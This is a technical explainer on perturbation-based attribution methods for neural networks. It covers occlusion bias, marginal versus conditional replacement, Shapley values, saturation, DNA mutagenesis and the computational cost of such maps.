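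With half the patches black, ResNet-50 assigned many photographs to a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It had apparently classified the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels had little to do with the original ones. The network was therefore not making its best guess from the parts still visible.

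Changing the fill colour to the dataset's average, one random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel made little difference. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias but did not remove it. Superpixels had the same problem, and Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar pattern with the superpixel method LIME. About a fifth of LIME's partly greyed-out images had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) as their top label. When a generative model filled the same regions, the top labels were spread almost evenly.

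This bias can make a map depend almost entirely on the arbitrary choice of replacement colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the lists of highest-scoring patches for every pair of colours. The lists agreed barely more than random lists would.

A vision transformer can leave patches out altogether, which a convolutional network cannot do. It first divides the image into patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers can combine information from any number of tokens, so the experimenter can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and run those layers on the rest, with their positions unchanged.

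Jain and colleagues removed image regions by deleting the corresponding tokens from the input of a transformer with 22 million parameters. Its prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the label changed, the new one was generally related to the old one. After they removed various regions from a photograph of a flatworm, the transformer's labels were "flatworm" or "sea slug", while ResNet-50's included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, because a transformer with blacked-out patches also had less bias than ResNet-50, though more than one with deleted tokens.

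Two things limit how far this applies to occlusion maps. Deleting tokens can explain the transformer but not a convolutional network already in use. Training ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out reduced the bias, but it produces a different network, a problem that retraining tests share. Jain and colleagues also removed many patches at once, whereas an occlusion map hides one at a time, so the distortion should be worse in LIME than in an occlusion map. However, the change of 0.09 outside the object's box shows that a single grey patch can matter too.

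### Marginal or conditional replacement

Some researchers argue that realistic replacements measure the wrong thing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its output is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it never uses x₂. In the data, each input is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the two are always equal.

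When both inputs are 1, the output is also 1, because it is a copy of x₁. Marginal sampling replaces x₁ with 0 or 1 at random, so the average output is 0.5 and x₁ scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Replacing x₂ doesn't change the output, so x₂ scores 0. Conditional sampling draws only values that fit the other input. Since x₂ is 1, x₁ can only be replaced with 1, which leaves the output unchanged. x₁ therefore scores 0, as does x₂, even though x₁ determines the output.

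Janzing and colleagues were concerned with Shapley values, which start with every input unknown, reveal them one by one and average each input's effect over all possible orders. The choice of sampling matters there too:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove one input, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

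With conditional Shapley values, x₂ gets half the credit because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. A user could conclude that the model relies on x₂, even though the model never uses it.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal sampling on causal grounds. Their causal claim concerns only the computation, in which a program's inputs cause its output regardless of what caused those inputs in the world. To find the effect of one input, an experimenter should therefore change it and leave the rest alone, even if the resulting combination never occurs in nature. They also criticise the justification for SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. Its developers used marginal averages as an approximation to conditional ones, but Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal averages to be the right quantity. By the same argument, when Zintgraf and colleagues replaced marginal sampling with conditional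 sampling, they measured a different quantity rather than just estimating the same one more accurately.

Advocates of conditional sampling argue that marginal sampling tests the model on inputs it will never receive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, attributes this position to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who worked on risk management. They objected that marginal sampling can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated features.

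For example, suppose training the small model had instead produced f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). When the inputs are equal, the second term is 0 and the output is still x₁, so no example in the data could distinguish this model from the first. But if x₁ becomes 0 while x₂ stays at 1, the output is −10. Marginal sampling now gives x₁ a score of 5.5 and x₂ a score of −5, although the output is always 0 or 1 in use. Both scores correctly describe the function, but they are large only because of inputs that never occur. Conditional sampling still gives both inputs a score of 0.

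Marginal sampling measures how the output would change if one input changed and the others did not, while conditional sampling measures how much the prediction depends on information that only that input provides. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal sampling for debugging and conditional sampling for measuring predictive importance in the observed data, and notes that the two agree only when the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the two methods can produce very different maps of the same photograph, and a high marginal score does not show that a region contains information missing from the rest of the image.

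### Choosing by purpose

Marginal replacements are the better choice for debugging a network. For example, a classifier of X-rays may be relying on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. Replacing the label with patches from the same corner of other X-rays would reveal this, whereas a good infilling model might hide it by inferring the hospital from the rest of the scan and redrawing the label. Sampling each patch whole, not pixel by pixel, keeps its texture natural. It also helps to apply the same replacements to a region that should not matter. If that region scores almost as highly as the label, the network may be responding to the borders of the patches.

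A good way to locate the evidence in a particular image is to use conditional replacements, preferably several samples from a generative model. It helps to check the filled images before reading the map. If the replacement has restored the hidden object, a low score means only that the object could be inferred from its surroundings, and a larger patch may be needed to remove it. Without a generative model, it is better to make maps with at least two simple replacements, such as grey and blur, and to treat any region that appears in only one map with suspicion.

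Predicting the effect of a real intervention requires an input that looks as it would after that intervention. Neither marginal nor conditional sampling guarantees this. If the intervention is removing a lamp from a room, marginal sampling replaces the lamp's pixels but leaves its shadow on the wall, and conditional sampling may use the shadow to draw the lamp again. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using causal knowledge to include a feature's indirect effects, which here would mean removing the shadow too. The simplest solution is to photograph the room again without the lamp or, for DNA, to enter the exact sequence that the laboratory will build.

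## Handling features that duplicate or depend on each other

Even with an ideal replacement, a part of the input can score zero although the network uses it, because something else in the input is enough to produce the same output. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes y = min(1, i₁ + i₂), so the output rises with the sum of the two inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there.

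Suppose the output is the sum of two inputs, i₁ and i₂, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one alone to 0 still leaves a sum of 1, so the output does not change and each input scores zero. Yet setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, so together they account for all of it. This is called saturation. The gradient is also zero for both inputs, because the sum is well above 1 and a tiny change in either has no effect. Switching from probabilities to log-odds does not help, because an output that does not change is the same on either scale.

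Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, which here is i₁ = i₂ = 0. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the difference between the two outputs among the inputs so that the shares add up to that difference. In this example, each input gets 0.5.

### When both features are necessary

The opposite problem arises when the output is the product of the inputs, y = i₁ × i₂. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets credit for the entire prediction.

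| | y = min(1, i₁ + i₂) | y = i₁ × i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of i₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Score of i₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |

Single-removal scores are therefore not additive, meaning that the score of a group can differ from the sum of its members' scores. They are also not complete, because the scores of all the features need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with everything removed. Both properties hold for a linear model with fixed replacement values, but a deep network is rarely linear over such large changes. So the shares that Rieke and colleagues calculated for each brain region are shares of the scores, not of the prediction.

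When features predict each other, conditional sampling gives them scores of zero. Marginal sampling avoids this, but it cannot reveal a duplicate feature in a saturated network, because the output stays the same whatever replaces the removed copy.

### Two binding sites where one is enough

Regulatory DNA often contains duplicate binding motifs. Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, trained a convolutional network on reporter assays, which measure how strongly a piece of DNA activates a nearby test gene. They describe sequences with two adjacent motifs, either of which is enough for the cell to activate the gene. An accurate network should predict the same activity when only one motif is mutated as when both are intact, so in-silico mutagenesis would find neither.

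In this case, a more accurate network gives a more misleading map. But a low score can also mean that the network never learned the motif. The rank correlation between Movva and colleagues' predictions and new measurements was at most 0.28, partly because the measurements were noisy, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between repeats. They cite duplication as a reason for using DeepLIFT, with shuffled sequences as references, instead of mutagenesis, but do not report how many motifs mutagenesis would have missed.

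### Larger patches and isolated features

The simplest remedy is to use a patch large enough to cover both copies. This takes no more forward passes than a small patch at the same stride, but it gives a coarser map and works only if the copies are close together. It also cannot distinguish the two examples in the table, since removing both inputs lowers the output by 1 in each.

Another approach is to insert one feature into an otherwise uninformative input, where no duplicate can hide its effect. Smaruj, Kamulegeya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting the CTCF-mediated sequence grammar of genome folding with AkitaV2*, using a convolutional network that predicts how DNA folds. They studied binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps shape the folds. Because nearby sites might mask the effect of removing one, they inserted each site into ten shuffled background sequences and measured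 how much the predicted folding changed.

Across 7,560 sites, these insertion scores correlated at more than 0.91 with the scores from disrupting the sites in their natural surroundings. Masking was apparently not a major problem for these sites, but Smaruj and colleagues had already excluded any site within 60 letters of another, which removed those with the closest possible duplicates.

Insertion has the opposite weakness to removal. In the saturated example, inserting either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so both get full credit. In the product example, inserting either input alone has no effect, so both score zero.

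### Removing two parts at once

Removing features in pairs can reveal duplicates that are far apart, but the number of pairs grows quickly. An image with n patches has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which form 19,110 pairs, while its individual pixels form about 1.26 billion pairs.

A DNA sequence of L letters has 9·L(L − 1)/2 double mutants, because it has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of positions and each pair has 3 × 3 combinations of alternative letters. The 145-letter sequences that Movva and colleagues used each have 93,960 double mutants, compared with 435 single ones. A sequence of 1,000 letters has about 4.5 million. Even testing every pair may not be enough, because if a sequence has three copies of a motif and any one is sufficient, removing two doesn't change the prediction.

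To detect an interaction, an experimenter compares the effect of a double mutation with the effect expected from the two single mutations. The expected effect depends on the scale. Suppose each mutation alone halves a prediction of 8 reads, and the two together reduce it to 2. Each single mutation lowers the prediction by 4 reads, but the pair lowers it by 6 rather than 8, which looks like an interaction. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each single mutation changes the prediction by −1 and the pair changes it by −2, so the effects add exactly and there is no interaction.

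Smaruj and colleagues tested pairs of mutations in the 100 CTCF sites with the highest insertion scores. They mutated the 19 letters at the core of each site and the 15 on each side, giving 1,176 pairs of positions. For weak mutations, the effect of a pair was close to the sum of the separate effects, up to a change of about −40 in the insertion score. After a strong mutation, a second one added less than expected. The researchers suggest that the strongest mutations stop CTCF from binding at all, leaving little for another mutation to disrupt. This resembles the product example, in which removing one input eliminates the whole output.

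They had expected pairs of mutations within the same triplet of DNA letters to be especially harmful, because each of the protein's DNA-binding "fingers" is thought to recognise one triplet. The averages showed no such pattern, but averaging over 100 sites could hide interactions that occur in only a few. The insertion score also uses squared differences, so effects that are additive on this scale may not be additive in the predicted folding.

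If a network generally scores two changes together below the sum of their separate scores, suspected interactions can be compared with ordinary pairs. *Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability* describes such a test with D2Deep, which predicts the effects of protein mutations. Two mutations together scored less than the sum of their separate scores, whether or not the positions were thought to interact. Simple addition would have treated this shortfall as an interaction in every pair, so the researchers took the expected score from the trend among control pairs matched for distance. In the tumour-suppressing protein p53, 10 of 12 previously validated pairs scored further above that trend than their controls did.

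### Interactions measured in cells

Laboratory measurements suggest that strong interactions between pairs of binding sites are uncommon, at least in the few enhancers studied closely. Lalanne, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers*, measured mutated versions of five mouse enhancers, using a 300-letter stretch of each. Each stretch has 403,650 possible double mutants, too many for their experiment, so they grouped the mutations by binding site and compared pairs of sites. They expected the effects to multiply, so that if disrupting either site alone halves the activity, disrupting both should leave a quarter of it.

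They found clear interactions in both directions, but these were rare outside one enhancer near the gene *Lama1*. Disrupting any one of eight sites in that enhancer removed more than 75 per cent of its activity. Disrupting a second site could not take the activity below its baseline, so disrupting both reduced activity by less than the multiplicative rule predicted.

An enhancer near *Gata4* was much more robust. No single site accounted for more than 75 per cent of its activity. With two exceptions, disrupting a pair of sites reduced activity no more than the multiplicative rule predicted, so there was little sign that the sites came in interchangeable pairs. Lalanne and colleagues conclude that this robustness involves more than pairwise interactions. An accurate network could therefore give low scores to both single sites and pairs in this sequence, and only removing larger groups would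 show how much the sites matter together.

Other measurements from the same enhancers resembled the product example. Lalanne and colleagues compared long fragments with pairs of shorter ones that covered the same stretch. Some long fragments were 7.2 to 15.3 times as active as the two short ones combined, so each short fragment had little activity on its own compared with the long one.

### Shapley values

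Removal measures a feature's effect when everything else is present, and insertion measures its effect when everything else is absent. The Shapley value averages over these two cases and all those in between. For feature i among n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The number of features in S is |S|, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present and replacements fill the rest. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

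With two features there are only two orders, so the calculation is short:

| | y = min(1, i₁ + i₂) | y = i₁ × i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding i₁ first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Effect of adding i₁ second | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value of i₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of i₂, by symmetry | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 1 in each network, so they are complete. But they are the same for both networks, although either input is enough in the first and both are necessary in the second. Shapley values alone therefore don't show whether covering one region would change the prediction.

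An exact calculation for 196 image patches would need about 10^59 altered images. The usual solution is to draw random orders of the patches, each of which takes about 196 forward passes. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, tested how many orders are enough when the features are the maps in a convolutional network's last convolutional layer. They used the estimated values to highlight parts of each photograph, kept only those parts and measured the average percentage fall in the class probability. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the fall was 22.9 per cent with one order, 17.5 with ten and 16.7 with a hundred. On ImageNet, it was 28.2, 27.5 and 27.5. Most of the improvement came from the first ten orders, but this test does not measure the accuracy of individual values.

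DeepLIFT can approximate Shapley values faster, but its simplest rule for nonlinear units can assign credit wrongly. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 3 and 2, and the reference for both is zero. That rule gives all the credit to the input of 2. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, because the output is zero if either input is set to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to approximate the Shapley values better.

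Shapley values also require the network's output on images with almost everything removed. Even a conditional generative model has difficulty filling in most of an image realistically (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021, *PredDiff*), so a Shapley value can include more responses to artificial inputs than the score from removing a single patch.

### Interaction terms in prediction difference analysis

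Blücher and colleagues keep the scores from prediction difference analysis, which they call PredDiff, and measure interactions separately. Let D(Y) be the output for the original input minus its average when plausible replacements fill region Y. The joint effect of two regions, Y and Z, is

J(Y, Z) = D(Y and Z together) − D(Y) − D(Z).

With zero as the only replacement, the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the saturated network and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the product. A positive value here means that the regions duplicate each other, and a negative value means that they depend on each other. With two features, the Shapley value of Y is D(Y) + J(Y, Z)/2. It cannot distinguish the two networks because dividing the interaction equally raises both scores from 0 to 0.5 in the saturated network and lowers both from 1 to 0.5 in the product.

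Averaging over replacements changes the size of the joint effect. Blücher and colleagues use a function that equals 1 if either of two inputs is 1, with all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally likely. When both inputs are 1, each scores zero on its own, but replacing both gives an average output of 0.75, so the joint effect is 0.25. Earlier researchers had used this function to argue against prediction difference analysis. Calculating the joint effect answers their objection, but a map of the single scores would still show zero for both inputs.

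Adding the single scores to the interaction terms for all pairs, triples and larger groups restores completeness. The number of terms rises from seven for three features to about 10^15 for 50. Blücher and colleagues therefore stop at pairs, accepting that the total may be incomplete.

For classifiers, they measure D as a difference in log probability, not the log-odds that Zintgraf and colleagues used. They argue that two regions should have no joint effect if, given the class, one provides no information about the other. Differences in log probability can satisfy this condition, unlike differences in probability or log-odds. The replacements for Y and Z must also be independent, or a correlation between the regions in the data can look like an interaction in the classifier. They therefore draw replacements for both regions twice and combine Y from one draw with Z from the other, which can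 create slightly unrealistic images.

The first test of the method used data generated from a formula with a known interaction. One term made a feature with a value of 1 contribute 5 when another feature was positive and 1 when the other feature was negative. The scores for single features split into two branches, and the joint effect recovered the shape of the interaction.

Blücher and colleagues then divided images of handwritten digits into about 50 superpixels and used 600 sampled replacements. For a 5, the strongest single region was a characteristic white space, which had a large joint effect with the corner enclosing it. In a comparison on 50 digits, the PredDiff maps settled within about 50 model runs per score, while the Shapley estimates were still noisy after 600. The comparison tested how quickly each method converges, not which is more accurate. The digit classifier was fully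 connected, not convolutional. They also applied the method to a convolutional network that identifies birds, but showed only five randomly selected photographs as a proof of concept.

To limit computation, they usually started with the highest-scoring superpixel and measured its joint effect with each of the others. With 50 superpixels, this reduces the number of pairs from 1,225 to 49. At 600 samples per pair, the joint replacements then take about 29,400 forward passes instead of 735,000. This method can miss perfect duplicates, because each scores zero when replaced alone and so neither would be chosen as the starting point.

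A safer way to look for duplicates is to test pairs of small patches inside each large patch that affects the prediction. Suppose removing a 64-pixel patch lowers a class probability by 0.5, but removing any one of its sixteen 16-pixel parts lowers it by no more than 0.02. Testing pairs only within that patch means 120 tests instead of 19,110 for the whole photograph, but it cannot find a duplicate elsewhere in the image.

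## Counting the forward passes

The settings of a perturbation map determine how many forward passes it needs, so an experimenter can calculate the number in advance. The running time also depends on the size of the network, the hardware, and how many altered inputs the hardware can process at once.

### Passes for one map

An occlusion patch k pixels wide, moving s pixels at a time, has (n − k)/s + 1 positions along a side of n pixels. For a square image, the number of passes is therefore

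((n − k)/s + 1)².

With n = 224, k = 16 and s = 4, there are 208/4 + 1 = 53 positions along each side, and the map takes 53² = 2,809 passes. The unaltered image needs one more. With a stride of 1, the number rises to 209² = 43,681. The stride affects this number much more than the patch size does. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of passes, but doubling the patch width to 32 pixels at a stride of 4 only reduces the number from 2,809 to 2,401.

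Published counts can differ slightly depending on which edge positions they include. The formula in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) omits the last position in each row and column, so it gives 52² = 2,704 passes for the same settings.

Prediction difference analysis takes one forward pass for each sample at each patch position. With k = 10, a stride of 1 and ten samples per position, a 224 × 224 image takes 215² × 10 = 462,250 passes.

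In-silico mutagenesis takes 3L passes for a sequence of L letters. That is 435 passes for 145 letters, 3,000 for 1,000 letters and 589,824 for Enformer's full input of 196,608 letters. Mutating only a window reduces the number. For example, *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* mutated positions 18 to 97 of each promoter, which takes 240 passes. A 500-letter window in Enformer's input would take 1,500 passes, although each would still process all 196,608 letters.

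Larger inputs need more passes, and each pass takes longer. *Oracle Supervision Transfers for Hyperparameter Prediction in Model-Based Image Denoising* (2026) timed a small network at 1,280 images a second for images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 212 a second for images of 512 by 768, which have six times as many pixels. At those speeds, an occlusion map with k = 16 and s = 4 would take 3,721 passes and 3 seconds for the smaller image, and 23,625 passes and 111 seconds for the larger one. Similarly, when mutating a whole DNA sequence, doubling its length doubles the number of variants and roughly doubles the work a convolutional network does for each, so the total work roughly quadruples.

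### From passes to operations

Most of the arithmetic in a convolutional network consists of multiply-adds, in which the network multiplies a value by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. Nakandala and colleagues count them for each convolutional layer as

(input maps × filter height × filter width) × (output maps × output height × output width).

The first bracket is the number of multiply-adds for one output value, and the second is the number of output values. The second layer of VGG-16, for example, has 64 input maps, 3-by-3 filters and 64 output maps of 224 by 224 units, so it needs 576 × 3,211,264, or about 1.85 billion, multiply-adds. The whole network needs about 15 billion per pass.

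| Map of a 224-pixel image | Passes | Multiply-adds with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, k = 45, s = 9 | 441 | 6.6 trillion |
| Occlusion, k = 16, s = 4 | 2,809 | 42 trillion |
| Occlusion, k = 16, s = 1 | 43,681 | 655 trillion |
| Prediction difference analysis, k = 10, s = 1, ten samples | 462,250 | 6,934 trillion |

Networks for short DNA sequences can be so small that the number of passes is a poor guide to the amount of computation. The network that Movva and colleagues trained has three convolutional layers of 120 filters, each five letters long. By the formula above, one pass takes about 20 million multiply-adds, so all 435 mutations of a 145-letter sequence take about 9 billion, less than a single pass through VGG-16. Mutating every letter in all of the roughly 487,000 sequences in their dataset would take 212 million passes, but only a little over 4,000 trillion multiply-adds,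 less than one prediction difference map with VGG-16.

### Running times in 2017 and 2026

Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on hardware from 2017 or earlier. That works out to about 385, 257 and 110 forward passes a second.

These rates include the program's other work, such as drawing the replacement patches. AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiply-adds per pass, a twentieth of VGG's number, but its maps took more than a quarter as long as VGG's. Much of AlexNet's 20 minutes was therefore probably spent on work other than the network's arithmetic, and a faster graphics card would not necessarily shorten that work. A complex replacement method can take longer than the network itself, as did the generative infilling that needed 0.2 seconds per patch.

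Recent measurements are easier to find for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ResNet-50 on an Nvidia T4, a low-power graphics card from 2018, and on four threads of a server processor. *GDEV-AI* (2026) tested it on 24 threads of a much newer processor. The waiting times below are calculated from the speeds they measured and exclude the time for making the replacements.

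| Hardware | Images per second | 441 passes | 2,809 passes | 43,681 passes | 462,250 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, 4 threads | 10.8 | 41 s | 4.3 min | 68 min | 11.9 h |
| Newer processor, 24 threads | 231 | 1.9 s | 12 s | 3.2 min | 33 min |
| T4, 32-bit numbers | 336.5 | 1.3 s | 8.3 s | 2.2 min | 23 min |
| T4, 16-bit numbers | 762.8 | 0.6 s | 3.7 s | 57 s | 10 min |

ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiply-adds per pass. If running time is proportional to the amount of computation, the T4 would take about 86 minutes for a VGG-16 prediction difference map in 32-bit arithmetic and 38 minutes in 16-bit. The 32-bit time is longer than the 70 minutes Zintgraf and colleagues reported, so running the method in 2026 does not by itself make it fast.

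Larger cards can be much faster. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) lists a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for Nvidia's H100. Multiplications and additions count separately towards the peak, so a VGG-16 pass takes 30 billion operations, and the card could perform at most about 33,000 passes a second. The map would take 14 seconds at that speed, but programs rarely reach it. At a tenth of the peak, the map would take a little over two minutes. Drawing 462,250 replacement patches could easily become the slowest step.

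Hardware fast enough for live video can still be slow to produce an explanation map. *High Utilization Energy-Aware Real-Time Inference Deep Convolutional Neural Network Accelerator* (2025) describes a specialised accelerator that runs VGG-16 in 13.35 milliseconds, or 75 times a second. At that speed, an occlusion map of 2,809 passes would take 37 seconds, and a prediction difference map would take 103 minutes.

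The arithmetic format can also affect the scores. Between 0.5 and 1, standard 16-bit floating-point numbers (float16) are about 0.0005 apart, so storing probabilities in this format may round away a drop from 0.9000 to 0.8999. Rounding matters more for a perturbation map than for ordinary classification, because each score is the difference between two outputs that are often nearly equal. It is sensible to compare a few patches in float16 and in higher precision before using the faster float16 for the whole map.

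### Comparison with gradient methods

A gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or about twice as much if the software also calculates gradients for the weights, which an explanation does not need. A gradient map therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, while the occlusion map with k = 16 and s = 4 needs 2,809 forward passes.

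Integrated gradients needs more computation because it calculates the gradient at a series of points between a reference input, such as a black image, and the actual input. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. This deals with the saturation that can make a single gradient zero, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that an accurate average takes extra computation. With 50 points, the method needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, or the equivalent of about 100 forward passes.

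Occlusion with 2,809 positions takes about 28 times as much computation as integrated gradients, and prediction difference analysis with 462,250 passes takes about 4,600 times as much. But occlusion with a grid of 196 non-overlapping patches, each 16 pixels wide, takes only twice as much. Nakandala and colleagues, whose tool speeds up occlusion, found occlusion and integrated gradients competitive in running time.

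The gap can also be small for short DNA or RNA sequences. *ENNGene* (Chalupová, Vaculík and colleagues, 2022) presents software that lets biologists train networks without programming and includes integrated gradients. For the 150-letter RNA sequences in its main example, integrated gradients with 50 points would take about 100 passes and in-silico mutagenesis would take 450. An ordinary computer can handle either, so the choice can depend on whether the biologist wants to know the effects of actual mutations.

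Computing gradients also takes more memory per image, because the software must keep the earlier layers' activations for the backward pass. With forward passes alone, it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, so the same card can usually process more images at once.

### When the network has thousands of outputs

These comparisons apply when the experimenter wants a map for only one output. A forward pass returns every output, so one set of perturbations is enough to produce maps for all of them. An ordinary backward pass starts from a single number and produces a map only for that number. The computation needed for gradient maps therefore grows with the number of outputs, while the computation needed for perturbation maps stays almost the same.

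The tutorial for fastISM, a program for in-silico mutagenesis, uses a network called DeepSEA Beluga, which takes 2,000 letters of DNA and predicts 2,002 chromatin features. Testing all three alternative letters at every position takes 6,000 passes, plus one for the original sequence. If a backward pass costs the same as a forward pass, the costs for m outputs are:

| Method | Passes for m outputs | Passes for 2,002 outputs | Outputs at which it costs as much as mutagenesis |
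|---|---|---|---|
| In-silico mutagenesis | 6,001 | 6,001 | — |
| Gradient | 1 + m | 2,003 | 6,000 |
| DeepLIFT with ten references | 11 + 10m | 20,031 | 599 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | 50 + 50m | 100,150 | about 119 |

The plain gradient still takes only a third as much computation as mutagenesis for this network. The two would take the same amount at 6,000 outputs, or at 3,000 if each backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. But integrated gradients takes almost 17 times as much as mutagenesis. With a single reference, DeepLIFT takes about as much as the gradient, but averaging over ten shuffled reference sequences, an option Shrikumar and colleagues used for DNA, takes more than three times as much as mutagenesis.

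If the experimenter tests only one substitution at each position, mutagenesis takes 2,001 passes, almost as many as the gradient's 2,003. The fastISM tutorial timed this case in 2020. A standard implementation, which ran the whole network for every substitution, took about 100 seconds for 100 sequences on a graphics card, or roughly 2,000 passes a second. At that rate, testing all three substitutions would take about three seconds per sequence and give results for all 2,002 features.

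An experimenter who needs only one feature, or the average of several, gains nothing from the other maps, because one backward pass can also start from an average. Storing every map can also take a lot of space. A table for 2,000 positions, four letters and 2,002 outputs contains 16 million numbers, or 64 megabytes at four bytes each, so tables for 100,000 sequences take up 6.4 terabytes.

Image classifiers also have many outputs, but users rarely want a map for each of 1,000 classes. Comparing the top five classes with integrated gradients would take the equivalent of about 300 forward passes, far fewer than the 2,809 needed for the occlusion map.

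### Total computation and waiting time

The perturbations in these procedures don't depend on each other's results, so the experimenter can run them in any order or all at once. Nakandala and colleagues call occlusion "embarrassingly parallel", a programming term for work that divides easily into independent parts.

The simplest way to use this is batching, or processing several altered inputs together. A graphics card can perform thousands of calculations at once, and one small image may not use all of its capacity. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, ResNet-50 took 5.4 milliseconds to process a single image on the T4, or about 185 images a second. A batch of 32 raised this to 336.5 images a second, 1.8 times as fast. In GDEV-AI, batching made the newer processor 2.9 times as fast but barely helped an older one, which peaked at about 7 images a second.

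The benefit of batching levels off once the hardware is fully occupied. *DEEP-GAP* (2026) found that the speed of ResNets on two graphics cards rose rapidly as the batch grew from 1 to 32 images. Beyond that point, a larger batch mainly takes longer to finish. Nakandala and colleagues got less than a twofold speedup from batching alone. Zintgraf and colleagues already used batches, so their running times include this benefit.

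Spreading the passes over several machines can shorten the wait much further. The prediction difference map that takes 23 minutes on one T4 would take about 86 seconds on 16 of them, plus the time to load the network and collect the results. The total computation stays the same, and so does the bill if the user pays for each card by the minute. A gradient map cannot be split up in this way because the network's layers have to run in order, but it takes only a small fraction of a second anyway.

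Reducing the total computation requires a different approach, such as reusing results for the unchanged parts of the input or estimating the map from fewer perturbations.

### When the cost decides the method

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT partly because perturbation methods "can be computationally inefficient", which the review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* calls a common drawback. These methods are inefficient for explaining one output, but that matters only if the total computation is large. It is negligible for mutating a short DNA sequence or for making a coarse occlusion map of one photograph, which takes about a second on a modest graphics card. For a network with thousands of outputs, mutagenesis can even take less computation than DeepLIFT with several references.

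Movva and colleagues chose DeepLIFT over mutagenesis partly because it is "orders of magnitude faster". The pass counts support this when explaining one output with a few references, but their network was small enough that mutagenesis was also practical. Their other reason, that mutagenesis can miss duplicate binding sites, is therefore stronger.

Computation time most often becomes prohibitive when explaining whole datasets. Applying occlusion at 2,809 positions to each of 50,000 photographs with ResNet-50 would take 140 million passes, or nearly five days on the T4 with 32-bit numbers. Prediction difference analysis would take more than two years, while gradient maps would take about five minutes. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* looked for a gradient-based substitute because mutating every letter required too much computation for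 large numbers of RNA sequences.

Researchers with enough computing power run mutagenesis at this scale. Michielsen and colleagues applied it to 9,929 RNA segments and averaged the predictions of five training runs. Mutating all 6,144 letters of each input would produce 183 million variants and require 915 million passes across the five networks. Limiting the scan to a sample of segments, or to the letters near each segment, would reduce the number of passes proportionally.

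Explaining even one three-dimensional scan takes many forward passes, because the patch also has to move through the depth. A scan of 91 by 109 by 91 voxels has 847,547 positions for a 3-voxel cube at a stride of 1. With ten samples per position, prediction difference analysis takes about 8.5 million passes, or 23.5 hours at 100 passes a second. Increasing the stride to 3 divides the number of passes by about 27. Zintgraf and colleagues avoided most of this computation in their study of brain scans because their classifier was a logistic regression, which needs only one multiply-add per voxel.

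Making a separate map for each frame of a video multiplies the number of passes by the number of frames. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, with 2,809 positions per frame, takes 842,700 passes, or 42 minutes for ResNet-50 on the T4. Explaining one frame in every 30 would take about 83 seconds, but could miss a brief event.

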